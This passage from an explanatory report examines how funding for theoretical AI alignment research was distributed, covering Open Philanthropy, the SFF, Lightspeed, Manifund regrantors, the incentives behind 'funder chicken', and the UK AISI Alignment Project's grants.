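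The lack of qualified judges is a less convincing reason to hold back, because a funder with Open Philanthropy's resources could have paid outside reviewers. But the small funding channels had not solved the problem either. The regrantors who funded theory mostly relied on other people's judgement of it.

The high bar could also deter theorists without leaving a public record. Open Philanthropy advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those marked with daggers. A theorist who took that advice would never have applied, so there would be no refusal to find.

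### Money from other parts of Open Philanthropy

The high bar applied to technical safety proposals, but Open Philanthropy had a separate budget for training people and building the field. That budget funded the three PIBBSS fellowship grants listed in Good Ventures' *PIBBSS* (2025), which totaled almost $1.7 million, and the 2025 ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment research. Open Philanthropy first recommended $200,000 for the conference, and Longterm Wiki's *Epistea*, a copy of the funder's database entry, lists a later total of $326,630. Open Philanthropy was paying to train theorists and bring them together in the same year that it set a high bar for many of their projects.

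The conference money went to Epistea, the Czech non-profit that supports both ACS and PIBBSS. Someone searching for Open Philanthropy's grants to ACS could easily mistake this grant for one, but there is no sign that ACS received any of the money.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, warns that parts of the 2025 guide may be outdated, but it doesn't seem to have published a new general position on theory. The clearest evidence of its position in 2026 was the $160 million grant to Resolution, which shows that it is willing to spend heavily on theory when a large team with an experienced leader combines it with experiments. That grant is little evidence of whether it would fund a lone theorist with an unusual idea.

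Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, has also begun to pay for such work through the SFF. The 2026 list pairs his name with Tallinn's and gives two amounts for each shared grant. If the amounts follow the order of the names, as they appear to, Moskovitz's share was $1 million for Dovetail, an agent foundations group, $435,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program at MIRI, $198,000 for James Payor and $166,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network. These total $1.8 million, slightly more than Lightspeed's eight theory awards combined. The recommendations came from the SFF's process, so Coefficient Giving's staff may not have changed their minds, but by 2026 a theorist could get Moskovitz's money without persuading them.

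PIBBSS got SFF money only from Tallinn that year. Moskovitz was already its largest known funder through Open Philanthropy, so the lack of SFF money from him doesn't mean he had rejected it.

### Funder chicken

A project can go without money even when every funder likes it. Manifund blames funder chicken on each funder's wish to save its own money while others pay. Suppose a small funder could give $50,000 to a project it thinks is worth as much as $80,000 of its usual grants. It also believes there is an 80% chance a larger funder will pay if it waits.

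If the small funder pays, it gains $30,000 of value, which is the $80,000 minus the $50,000 it gave up. If it waits, it keeps its money and expects to gain $64,000, which is 80% of $80,000. It therefore waits, and if the larger funder is also waiting for somebody else to go first, the project gets nothing.

Let V be the value of the project, C its cost and q the chance that the larger funder will pay. The small funder should pay only if:

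V − C > qV

A speculation grant changes the calculation, because the full round in effect repays the grantmaker's budget if it later approves the project. The expected cost falls from C to (1 − q)C, so the condition becomes:

V − (1 − q)C > qV

If q is below 1, this simplifies to V > C. The small funder no longer has to guess what the larger one will do and only has to judge whether the project is worth its price. In the example, paying is now worth $70,000 and waiting is still worth $64,000. The project also gets its money sooner, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

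This works less well for unusual theory, because the repayment comes only if the full round's evaluators approve the grant. With a budget of $500,000 and grants of $50,000, someone whose choices are approved 80% of the time can make about 50 grants before the money runs out, compared with about 11 for someone whose choices are approved 10% of the time. A person who wants to keep making grants therefore has a strong reason to choose projects the evaluators will probably like, which are also the projects most likely to get funded anyway.

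Speculation grants also don't stop the largest funders from holding back in the hope that another will fund a project. One commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading that SFF grantmakers were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. Another participant wanted large funders to repay anyone who had backed an excellent project early, whether or not they belonged to a particular scheme. That would cover more donors, but the large funders would have to agree to spend some of their money on work that somebody had already paid for.

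### How independent were the small channels?

Jaan Tallinn's money went to at least six of the eight projects, five through Lightspeed and one, PIBBSS, through the SFF. It makes little sense to say that Tallinn, the SFF's main donor, had passed on Lightspeed's grantees, since he was funding them on the advice of a different group of evaluators.

The SFF round that ran alongside Lightspeed had a second funder, the Future of Life Institute, which allows a rare comparison. The institute gave about $1.55 million to four organisations, none of which works mainly on speculative theory. It gave nothing to ACS, PIBBSS or Timaeus, and Tallinn funded the SFF's grants to all three. This is the closest example on record to a funder considering these projects and deciding not to fund them, but the two donors may just have divided the recommendations between them.

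Open Philanthropy and the LTFF also shared money and staff. Open Philanthropy provided 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. If that share applied to every grant, about $81,000 of the $180,200 that PIBBSS got from the LTFF in June 2022 came indirectly from Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working for Open Philanthropy. She warned readers not to treat a decision by one as a sign of what the other would do, which suggests that the two could still reach different conclusions.

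Like Habryka, Larsen worked for more than one channel. He was a guest manager at the LTFF in 2023 and became the largest funder of theory among Manifund's regrantors two years later. His employer, the AI Futures Project, received more than $1.5 million from Tallinn through the SFF in 2025. Three other regrantors, Joel Becker, Gavin Leech and Marius Hobbhahn, received LTFF grants in 2022.

People may still decide differently when the rules change. Both grants Larsen wrote up for the LTFF in 2023 were for studying the insides of trained models, but he gave most of his Manifund budget to theory. His views or the proposals he saw may have changed in between, but at Manifund he also didn't need anyone else to agree. Manifund gave an experienced grantmaker more freedom, which is useful, but he was someone the older funders had already consulted.

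### The Alignment Project

The newest large source of money for theory is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AISI launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has since grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The largest contribution AISI names is £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* gives this amount as $7.5 million, and at that exchange rate the whole fund is worth about $36 million. That is roughly 20 times what Lightspeed gave to theory, although the Alignment Project also pays for experiments.

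The projects include a good deal of theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They ask, among other things, how to design an AI's memory, since developers can make an AI forget in a way that people can't. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

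A third project, at the non-profit LawZero, has something in common with Thane Ruthenis's plan for a world-model without goals. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checking part to be as little like an agent as possible. The methods are very different from Ruthenis's, but an ambitious plan for safe AI without goals can evidently attract institutional money when a well-known scientist leads it.

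AISI's choice of topics supports the regrantors' belief that there was a gap. When it opened the fund, AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also dealt with the shortage of judges more directly than Open Philanthropy had. Staff assessed every application, helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

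The gap has narrowed but not closed. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and accepted fewer than one in 13, so many reasonable proposals must have failed. Its process is also slow and formal compared with a regrant. Its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so even the smallest was larger than the $40,000 Ruthenis got from Larsen. The $200,000 Ruthenis had hoped for would have been well within that range, but it isn't known whether he applied.
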